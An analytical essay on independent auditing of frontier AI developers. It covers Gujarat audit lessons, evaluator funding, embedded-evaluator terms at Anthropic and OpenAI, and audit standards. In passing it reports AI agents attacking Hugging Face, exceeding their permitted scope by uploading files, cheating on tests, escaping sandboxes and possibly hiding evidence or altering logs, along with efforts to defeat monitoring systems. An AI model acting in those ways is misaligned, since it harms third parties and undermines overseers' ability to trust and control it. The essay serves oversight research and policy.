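Towards the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the factories under the old system, whose auditors had not known that their readings could be checked. Those auditors had reported that 93% of factories met the limit on particles in boiler smoke, but in the repeat readings 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. An auditor who makes up a number has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

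Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at factories that hadn't chosen them than at factories that had, so the improvement didn't come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution at factories in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference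 in pollution. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The worst polluters probably reacted most because they were the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in less than 10% of cases when readings were slightly over the limit, but in over 70% when they were more than ten times the limit. Accurate audits mattered because the regulator acted on them. American frontier developers face no comparable federal penalty, so an honest audit might change their behaviour less.

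### Which part of the package worked

The experiment can't show which of the changes had the largest effect. Each factory got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat readings together or not at all, and the fee was also nearly twice the usual price. With 473 factories, the experiment was too small to test each change separately and get meaningful results.

The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution in the new system drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise it, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the jump. They also found tentative signs that repeat readings worked on their own. At factories under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately if the colleges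 had recently rechecked one of the firms' clients.

Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If a factory can still choose its auditor, the auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone rechecks the readings. An assigned auditor who is paid too little can't afford to take the measurements. If the fee is generous but nobody rechecks the readings, the auditor can keep the money and invent the numbers. This reasoning is plausible, and it implies that a government that copies only the cheapest part shouldn't expect the same results.

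The researchers tentatively estimated that the whole package cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300. But they followed it for only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the rechecks might have started to collude with the auditors.

In every market the researchers knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Governments had mostly responded to scandals by restricting what else auditors could sell to their clients. The United States went further in 2002, after the accounting fraud at Enron, when Congress created a non-profit board to oversee the auditors of public companies. The board decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported making companies change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed. Companies still choose and pay the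 firms that audit their accounts.

### Top marks before an outbreak

In July 2011 an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, a score of 96% and the rating "superior", although he noted on the first page of his report that the farm put no disinfectant in the water it used to wash the melons. Within weeks, people who had eaten its melons began falling ill with listeria, a bacterial infection, and at least 33 of them died. The farm had paid for the audit. It had hired PrimusLabs, which subcontracted the visit to a smaller firm.

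The law professors Timothy Lytton and Lesley McAllister examine audits paid for by the audited company in *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (2014). A food company wants a certificate that satisfies the shops it supplies, at the lowest price and with the least disruption. The shops want the certificate too, but they usually leave the company to pay for it, so neither side necessarily demands a thorough audit.

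Who pays for an inspection can affect its result, as a case from 2008 shows. An auditor hired by the Peanut Corporation of America rated its factory in Georgia "superior" a few months before salmonella in the company's products killed nine people. Nestlé had earlier sent its own inspectors to the company's factories, found serious hygiene problems and refused to buy from it. Contaminated peanuts in Nestlé's food would have hurt Nestlé, so its inspectors had no reason to overlook problems.

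Accreditation could have helped somewhat in the Jensen case. An accreditor could have asked how PrimusLabs trained and supervised its subcontractor, and whether a visit of a few hours was long enough. It could have done less about the lack of disinfectant in the water, because accreditors assess whether an auditor applies a standard properly. If the standard lets a farm score 96% without disinfecting its water, an auditor can follow it and still pass a dangerous farm.

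### Credit ratings before 2008

The credit rating agencies that Scholl compares to verifiers had the same conflict of interest, because banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that money influenced the ratings, though the agencies may also have misunderstood the housing market, as many people did. Griffin and Tang found that within a single agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings judged more accurately than the business-oriented staff who assigned them. The gap between the two groups' judgments predicted later downgrades, so the agency employed people who could see the problem. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors.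 Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

The rating agencies had something close to accreditation. The SEC recognised certain agencies, and many financial rules depended on their ratings. In 2006 Congress set conditions for recognition, including disclosure of conflicts of interest, but barred the SEC from regulating the substance or methods of ratings. The SEC could therefore check that an agency had a conflicts policy, but couldn't tell it that its top rating for a bundle of risky mortgages was wrong.

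After the crash, the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law of 2010 required a study first, and the SEC never adopted the idea. One narrower change came in 2008, when New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree that issuers would pay for ratings up front. This made it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee when it disliked the rating, though it could still choose a different agency next time.

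### What an accreditor can and can't see

An accreditor reads an auditor's procedures, checks its staff's qualifications, looks for conflicts of interest and watches some audits in person. These checks can remove auditors that are incompetent or that sell advice to the companies they certify.

The accreditor seldom learns whether a particular verdict was right, because checking would mean examining the audited company again, which is expensive and isn't normally the accreditor's job. An auditor who knows an assessor is watching also has every reason to be thorough that day. The Gujarat auditors had valid certificates, and only the repeat readings showed how much they were making up.

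Accreditors of testing laboratories can partly address this problem by having each laboratory test a sample with known contents, such as blood with a measured amount of cholesterol, and comparing the results. An accreditor of AI evaluators could do the same with a model that has a planted fault, such as a tendency to leave its sandbox when nobody seems to be monitoring it. Evaluators who missed the fault would have to improve before they could audit anyone. This would test their competence, but because they would know they were being tested, it wouldn't show whether they were too lenient with paying clients.

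An AI model is in one respect easier to recheck than a factory, since the developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested. If the auditor reported two escapes in a thousand trials and a second team counted 40 in the same test, chance couldn't plausibly explain the difference. The Accord requires auditors to give an opinion on whether a developer's controls are "operating as intended", which is much harder to recheck because two careful teams could read the same logs, interview the same engineers and disagree.

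### Who pays the evaluators

The small groups that test frontier models deal with the conflict in different ways. METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, is funded mainly by donations. In late November 2026 it said on its website that it had never accepted funding from AI companies and could not take donations from employees of frontier developers, or donations made at their direction. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, and a contract with the EU's AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR takes no payment for assessing risks from frontier models.

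It isn't a large organisation by the standards of the companies it studies. RAND (2024), a research institute, announced that it and METR would share about $38 million from the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders. In METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the organisation sought roughly $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026. That adds up to about $15 million, the same as Sexton's figure for CAISI's budget. Money may not be the tightest limit, though. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

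METR refuses fees from developers but still partly depends on them, because they give it free access to their models and large amounts of free computing credit. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw both. METR would then lose much of its ability to study that developer, though no income. Donors can also create pressure. A donor motivated by fear of an AI catastrophe might be more eager to renew a grant after an alarming report than after a dull one.

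Apollo Research, another of the evaluators that signed an agreement with OpenAI in November, charges for its work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that clients generally pay the market price and that the fee never depends on the result. Apollo doesn't accept grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and staff with a financial interest in a developer stay out of that developer's evaluation. These rules are sensible, and a fixed fee removes the most direct incentive to please the client. But a developer that dislikes a report can still hire a different evaluator the following year.

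Apollo Research argues that evaluators should earn a fair wage, and defends charging clients until a better source of funding is available. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need "a viable business model". The argument for charging will become stronger if audits become routine. Philanthropists may pay for research on whether AI agents escape their sandboxes, but they have much less reason to pay for the audits that every large developer in Illinois will need each year from 2028.

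Commercial auditors already take payment from the companies they assess. Schellman, which sells accredited assessments on this basis, certified Anthropic's AI management system. Its chief executive, Avani Desai, objects in *Schellman CEO* (Desai 2026) to the Accord's lack of rules on auditors, as does the National Law Review. Without such rules, two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might also judge controls it helped to design, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks.

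Her firm would probably gain business if developers had to use accredited assessors, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make her wrong about the gap. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and an independent review of each assessor's quality, with accreditation "where appropriate". Most of this would help readers judge an audit, but none of it would stop a developer from replacing an auditor for being too strict. An independent review could come closer to the Gujarat rechecks if the reviewers repeated some of the tests rather than only reading the assessor's files.

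### A small field with many connections

Personal ties can compromise an auditor's independence even when the audited company doesn't pay the auditor. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have also objected to ties between people at METR and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes.

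One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A spokesperson for METR said that Christiano joined after the investigation had finished. That answers part of the concern about independence, but an accreditor would also want to know when he and OpenAI began discussing the position and whether the investigator knew. The published findings were unflattering to OpenAI, but readers can't compare them with what a team without the connection would have written.

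An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR. People in the industry told Curi, probably correctly, that AI research has always been a small world and that former employees of developers are well suited to evaluate models. A strict ban on such moves would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems. California's 12-month limit for registered auditors is milder, but it is also easier to apply in accounting, where a firm can usually send someone else.

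Concern about effective altruism is instead about an evaluator's beliefs. People who fear AI may be inclined to find danger, which would make them less lenient towards developers but could still make an audit unfair. Published methods and repeatable tests would help with both kinds of bias, because critics could point to specific errors instead of guessing at motives.

### The Gujarat package for frontier developers

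If the main problem is that developers choose and pay their auditors, a system like Gujarat's could be tried with the six companies that signed the Accord.

| Part of the package | In Gujarat | A possible version for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice of auditor** | Random assignment to each factory | An outside body assigns auditors for several years at a time |
| **Payment** | A flat fee from a central fund | Developers pay into a shared fund that sets the fee in advance |
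| **Rechecks** | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings | A second team repeats a random share of tests on the same version of the model |
| **Reward for accuracy** | Higher pay for auditors whose readings match the repeats | Higher pay where tests give comparable numbers |

Random assignment would need some changes for frontier AI. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex industries, which would include frontier AI, because a new auditor needs time to learn how a client works. There are also far fewer auditors to choose from than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. If only five organisations could competently test a frontier model and three had ties to a particular developer, that developer's auditor would have to be drawn from the other two.

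If SAFA ran the fund, no single developer could punish its auditor by withholding money. But SAFA's founders might all prefer auditors who don't delay releases, and together they could still set low fees or drop a strict firm from the list. A fund controlled by a government or an independent board would avoid this, provided that developers couldn't stop paying into it.

Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition that is supposed to produce better tests, and that objection also applies here. The bonus for accuracy could replace some of that competition, because an auditor would earn more by matching the second team's findings. But the bonus might also discourage auditors from inventing new tests, since a fault that only one team knows how to find would look like a mistake.

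### Who would accredit AI auditors

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent board to keep rules for AI audits up to date. They distinguish standards for what an AI system or its maker must do from standards for how an auditor should check, and they doubt that a fixed version of either would last. ChatGPT, for example, changed its underlying model and then gained image handling in less than a year, so an audit designed for the original product would soon have missed much of what it could do.

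Manheim and colleagues want a board that would have auditors examine how a developer builds its models and how seriously its staff take safety, as well as test the finished product. They compare this with nuclear power and medicines, where inspectors can't tell whether something is safe from the end result alone. They also think that standards and audits led by industry lack credibility, which is a reasonable worry about SAFA, given its founders' conflict of interest. But good audit rules don't automatically fix the market for audits. The American board that oversees accountants also inspects samples of individual audits and can punish firms for poor work, which is probably as important as its rules.

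Several existing bodies could accredit AI auditors, and *Repurposing the Wheel* (CSET, 2023) proposes a study that could help the government choose among them. National accreditors such as UKAS and ANAB have the procedures and already accredit certifiers of AI management systems, but they would need to hire or borrow people who can judge whether a test of a model's hacking skills is sound. Alternatively, a state or federal agency could license verifiers.

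NIST is another candidate, since it already accredits private laboratories, including ones that test encryption products, through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program. Its testing centre, CAISI, could also repeat a sample of the auditors' tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. CAISI would need more staff and money, and developers would have to let it test the same model version the auditor tested.

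## What auditors are allowed to see and publish

Even an accredited auditor with no ties to a developer can report only on what the developer lets it examine. This access could range from asking the finished model questions, as a customer does, to reading the training data, the staff's internal messages and the records of every failed test.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer for weeks or months. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic described its terms on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November, and they interpreted the promise quite differently.

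### Anthropic's terms

Six METR employees have office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's syndicated report *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

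METR can't see Anthropic's customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share the architecture, after internal approval, when an assessment depends on it.

Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. METR's team must keep its work from other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on different projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer people at METR who can check the team's reasoning.

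Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives four criteria for a good evaluator:

- It has the expertise to assess frontier models and knows how tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims.
- It is independent, with no equity in the developer and no financial or operational dependence on it.
- It has enough access to examine training and safeguards.
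- It is free to publish what it finds.

Anthropic's other evaluators don't yet meet all four. The company is developing three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in this tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier will see more and be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

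Accenture, a large consulting firm, will test models and their safeguards through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Because Accenture would be investing alongside a developer and also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, it will find it hard to show that it is financially independent.

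Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

### Four separate tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI divided its first phase among four organisations. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

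Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. To assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, they will test four claims: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, they will get selected models, including unreleased ones, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They will also get relevant training data, test results and monitoring records.

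METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results on tasks. METR can choose its own priorities within that run and examine checkpoints, records of what the model did, and whatever OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a separate test of the monitors.

Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended, and look for gaps. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this sounds a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

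The table compares the main terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Systems open to inspection** | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with three exceptions | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Checkpoints and records from one training run | Transluce: models and documents that OpenAI approves. Goodfire: "deep access" to internal models |
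| **Contact with staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; others only after Apollo involves OpenAI | No terms reported | Transluce: approved researchers. Goodfire: no terms reported |
| **Length of stay** | No end date reported | Four months | No length reported | No length reported |
| **Redactions** | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information |
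| **Publication** | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | Findings, after redaction |
| **Payment** | No fee, but free model access and computing credit | Apollo normally charges the market price | No fee, but free model access and computing credit | No terms reported |

### What staff may tell an assessor

Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

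Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for three days in October. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If it can't see those records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, readers would learn that Apollo asked for an attestation and didn't receive one, but probably not what the engineer said.

An employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge, which is a good reason to want more than one person's word. Financial auditors also ask a client's managers to confirm certain facts in writing. Under American auditing rules, an auditor normally cannot give a clean opinion if a manager refuses, but Apollo's terms set no fixed consequence for a refusal.

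The rule could also reveal the engineer's identity to OpenAI. When Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to a statement, OpenAI learns that somebody made it, and the list of approved staff may be short enough to guess who. If an employee who isn't on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI told NPR, which produced the report, that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

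Employees had a recent reason to be careful. About six weeks before the agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

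Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders also refer to a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They say the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the evidence, and it may have legal reasons not to, so outsiders can't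 tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if the researchers thought their job allowed them to share something that company policy prohibited.

The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded auditors and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that it would have said so in any case. Written rules would be better evidence that it agrees. They would also give the company a fairer basis for disciplining anyone who breaks them, and an engineer who knows what she may tell an assessor has less to fear from answering a question.

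### Conclusions without the evidence

An assessment METR published on 5 November shows how much a redaction can remove from a report. METR used internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

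METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely. It also had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

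METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment, which is better than relying on Anthropic's alone but much worse than being able to check the evidence themselves.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. The argument is serious but also convenient for Anthropic, because the same details are commercially valuable.

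McCandlish said that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators. The project's terms let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public. The October agreement limits redactions to narrow categories, so it should allow METR to publish more. But if one of those categories covers information that could help rivals, Anthropic could make many of the same redactions again.

Even so, evaluators' rights to publish have grown quickly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote each developer a private report, and the developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

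An evaluator can also judge the redactions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted version of its report with METR, and the review described what the public version left out. A similar check on METR's own reports would need a second organisation, perhaps CAISI, with permission to read everything.

### Six days on the Hugging Face case

Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. They first had two days on site and returned twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

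If all three investigators had spent six eight-hour days only reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files, they would have had about seven seconds for each. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

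This probably affected some findings more than others. A program can count messages fairly reliably, and an investigator can check a sample by hand. Establishing why the agents attacked is much harder. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked, but this depends on interpreting what the agents wrote, so a missed exchange could change the conclusion. The investigators were open about these limits, and without their work the public would have had only OpenAI's version.

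Outside testers have got more certain results from longer visits and narrower tasks. METR's *Updates* lists two 2026 projects in which one or two people spent three weeks trying to defeat a developer's system for monitoring its own agents, first at Anthropic and then at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities both times. A developer can reproduce and fix a vulnerability, so these findings are easier to verify than a theory about motives.

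More time wouldn't help auditors if the records were false. In October METR warned that AI systems could start to hide evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended that developers protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as their most important security systems. An assessor who receives only a copy of the logs can't tell whether an agent altered them first.

### Altman's promise and METR's proposal

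In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's November terms fall well short of this. The assessors have narrow tasks, only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read Slack, the staff messaging service. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly abandon. His dismissal gives him a reason to be hostile, but he also knows better than most what the Hugging Face investigators needed.

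OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It is right that there are no standards, as Anthropic had also said in September. But Altman promised the access that an employee has, which includes reading Slack, and that promise can be checked without an industry standard. Anthropic's agreement with METR, a month earlier, also showed that a developer could offer more.

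Mowshowitz agrees that the terms don't meet the promise, but he welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks their investigations will be valuable. OpenAI also calls this a first phase. The comparison with Anthropic looks less one-sided when its other evaluators are included, because one of them, SecureBio, needs permission to publish anything.

METR has described in more detail what an assessor needs. On 14 October it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. It also proposed a way to assess alignment, which Mother Jones describes as an attempt to understand the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents. Assessors who run their own experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the code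 for training models and the company's simulation tools.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes fairly close to this, apart from the restriction on architecture. Apollo's terms don't meet the standard for private interviews, because OpenAI chooses the staff and has to confirm anything Apollo can't prove. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work there would be "less expansive" than the alignment proposal. It limited the first phase to a single training run, so METR could miss a problem that appears only in another run or in a model that staff already use.

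METR would benefit from wide access, so its proposal isn't a neutral benchmark. Developers also have legitimate security concerns. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator with secrets from several developers would be an attractive target. Working on the developer's own computers, as METR does at Anthropic, reduces that risk while still letting the evaluator see the evidence.

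### Collaboration, evaluation and audit

These agreements cover several kinds of work. One is research collaboration, in which outsiders and the company's staff study a problem together, mainly to help the company improve its product. Goodfire's work fits this description best. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't meant to tell the public how safe they are.

In an evaluation, outsiders answer a question about a model or a company using methods they choose. OpenAI described its earlier outside testing as open-ended work of this kind, in which each team arrives at its own claim about what a model can do. Apollo's project and both of METR's are evaluations. Transluce and SecureBio are doing a narrower version, judging tests or arguments the developer produced. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also did this, examining Anthropic's case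 that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low.

An audit against a fixed standard checks whether a company meets requirements set in advance. Two competent auditors should reach the same verdict, and the company can fail. None of the current engagements is an audit in this sense. METR was careful to make this distinction even when its work was much smaller. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early testing for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and says that outside evaluators need formal arrangements and commitments on access.

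METR's work at Anthropic could become close to an audit, because Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to verify that it keeps its safety commitments. But Anthropic wrote those commitments and can change them, so METR would check the company against its own plan, as an auditor under the Accord would.

The Accord asks for an external "auditor or evaluator", so a company can keep its commitment without an audit. OpenAI's first assessments may still be too narrow to meet the Accord's terms, because they concentrate on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, while the Accord also covers controls against biological and chemical threats.

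Turning one of these evaluations into an audit would require a standard as well as better access. One of Apollo's four claims is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. Apollo might plant 100 such attempts and find that the monitors catch 93. An evaluator can publish that number and explain why it seems worrying or reassuring. An auditor would need the standard to specify how many the monitors must catch, how well the test attempts must be hidden, and whether auditors can assume that a model would behave the same way outside a test it suspects.

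## Whether there is enough knowledge to write a standard for frontier AI

It isn't clear that anyone knows enough to choose those pass marks. Standards for older dangers mostly recorded what careful engineers already did. By the time American engineers published a national boiler code in 1915, they could calculate how thick a steel plate had to be for a given pressure. An inspector could fill a finished boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure and look for leaks. The committee behind the Cyanide Code knew that mines can stop cyanide solution from giving off poisonous gas by keeping it alkaline. Companies could still argue about the cost of safety or who should check, but they largely agreed on what a safe boiler was.

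AI experts don't agree on what would show that an advanced model is safe. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit, and two of the people he interviewed disagree about how to test. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the evaluator Transluce, objects that such samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, which makes it hard for a committee to write a single procedure.

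The objection that too little is known to write a standard applies mainly to performance standards, and much less to rules on how a company organises its work. A boiler inspector measures pressure because too much pressure bursts boilers. Nobody has yet found a test result that predicts as reliably whether an AI agent will break into someone's network. A committee could still pick a threshold, but passing it might mean little, and the certificate could make people less careful.

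### Starting with process

Supporters of standards reply that a standard can begin with such rules and add thresholds as measurement improves. Developers already agree on some of them. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies. All three included tests meant to bring out a model's full capabilities, a schedule for those tests, and conditions for halting development or deployment. OpenAI's *frontier governance framework* also draws on ISO/IEC 42001.

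OpenAI argues that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Shared definitions would help even if a standard set no pass mark. For example, if two developers counted sandbox escapes in the same way, outsiders could at least compare the counts.

But a standard that starts by covering only process may stay that way. The oil industry's RP 75 remained a management-system standard for decades. An AI committee could guard against this by giving clauses an expiry date. For example, its clause on testing might lapse after 18 months unless the committee added a threshold or published its reasons for not adding one.

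### One requirement written three ways

A standard might require a developer's internal agents to stay within their authorised scope. The committee would first have to define "scope", and two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September show why. In April 2026, a group of agents had to complete a workbook using only local files. One of them uploaded files to the public internet and sent the others a link, which clearly broke the instructions.

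The other incident, from October 2025, is less clear. A model couldn't find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and later tried to cite that file in its answer. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes this as an attempt to cheat on a test. Whether the model also exceeded its scope depends on whether it was allowed to upload anything. A standard could settle such cases by forbidding anything the developer hasn't explicitly allowed.

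The committee could then write the requirement as a management clause, a testing clause or a performance clause.

| | Possible wording | What an auditor could verify | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Management clause** | The developer writes down each agent's permissions, records its actions and investigates every breach before the model moves to the next stage | Whether the permissions and records exist, who investigated a sample of breaches, and who approved the next stage | Agents leave their scope every week, and the developer files a good report each time |
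| **Testing clause** | Before each stage, the developer runs the model on 3,000 tasks from a shared set and counts the breaches | Whether the developer tested the right version, ran every task and counted correctly; the auditor can repeat a sample | The developer finds 200 breaches, reports them accurately and carries on |
| **Performance clause** | The model commits no breaches in those 3,000 runs | Everything in the testing clause, and whether the count is zero | The tasks don't resemble the agent's real work, or the model recognises the test |

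OpenAI already has something like the management clause. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. An auditor could check that the review took place and that the reviewers had seen the test results. But OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, so a standard would need to specify when that review is compulsory.

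OpenAI also tests whether its models stay within their scope. In September it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had regressed compared with GPT-6 Astra.

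OpenAI could therefore measure this behaviour well enough to tell two of its own models apart, and it acted on the result. A standard could require every new model to do at least as well as the developer's previous one. Companies might agree to that more easily than to an absolute threshold, but it would be unfair. It would let a developer whose agents often exceeded their scope carry on as before, while holding one with well-behaved agents to a much stricter test.

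### What 300 clean runs can support

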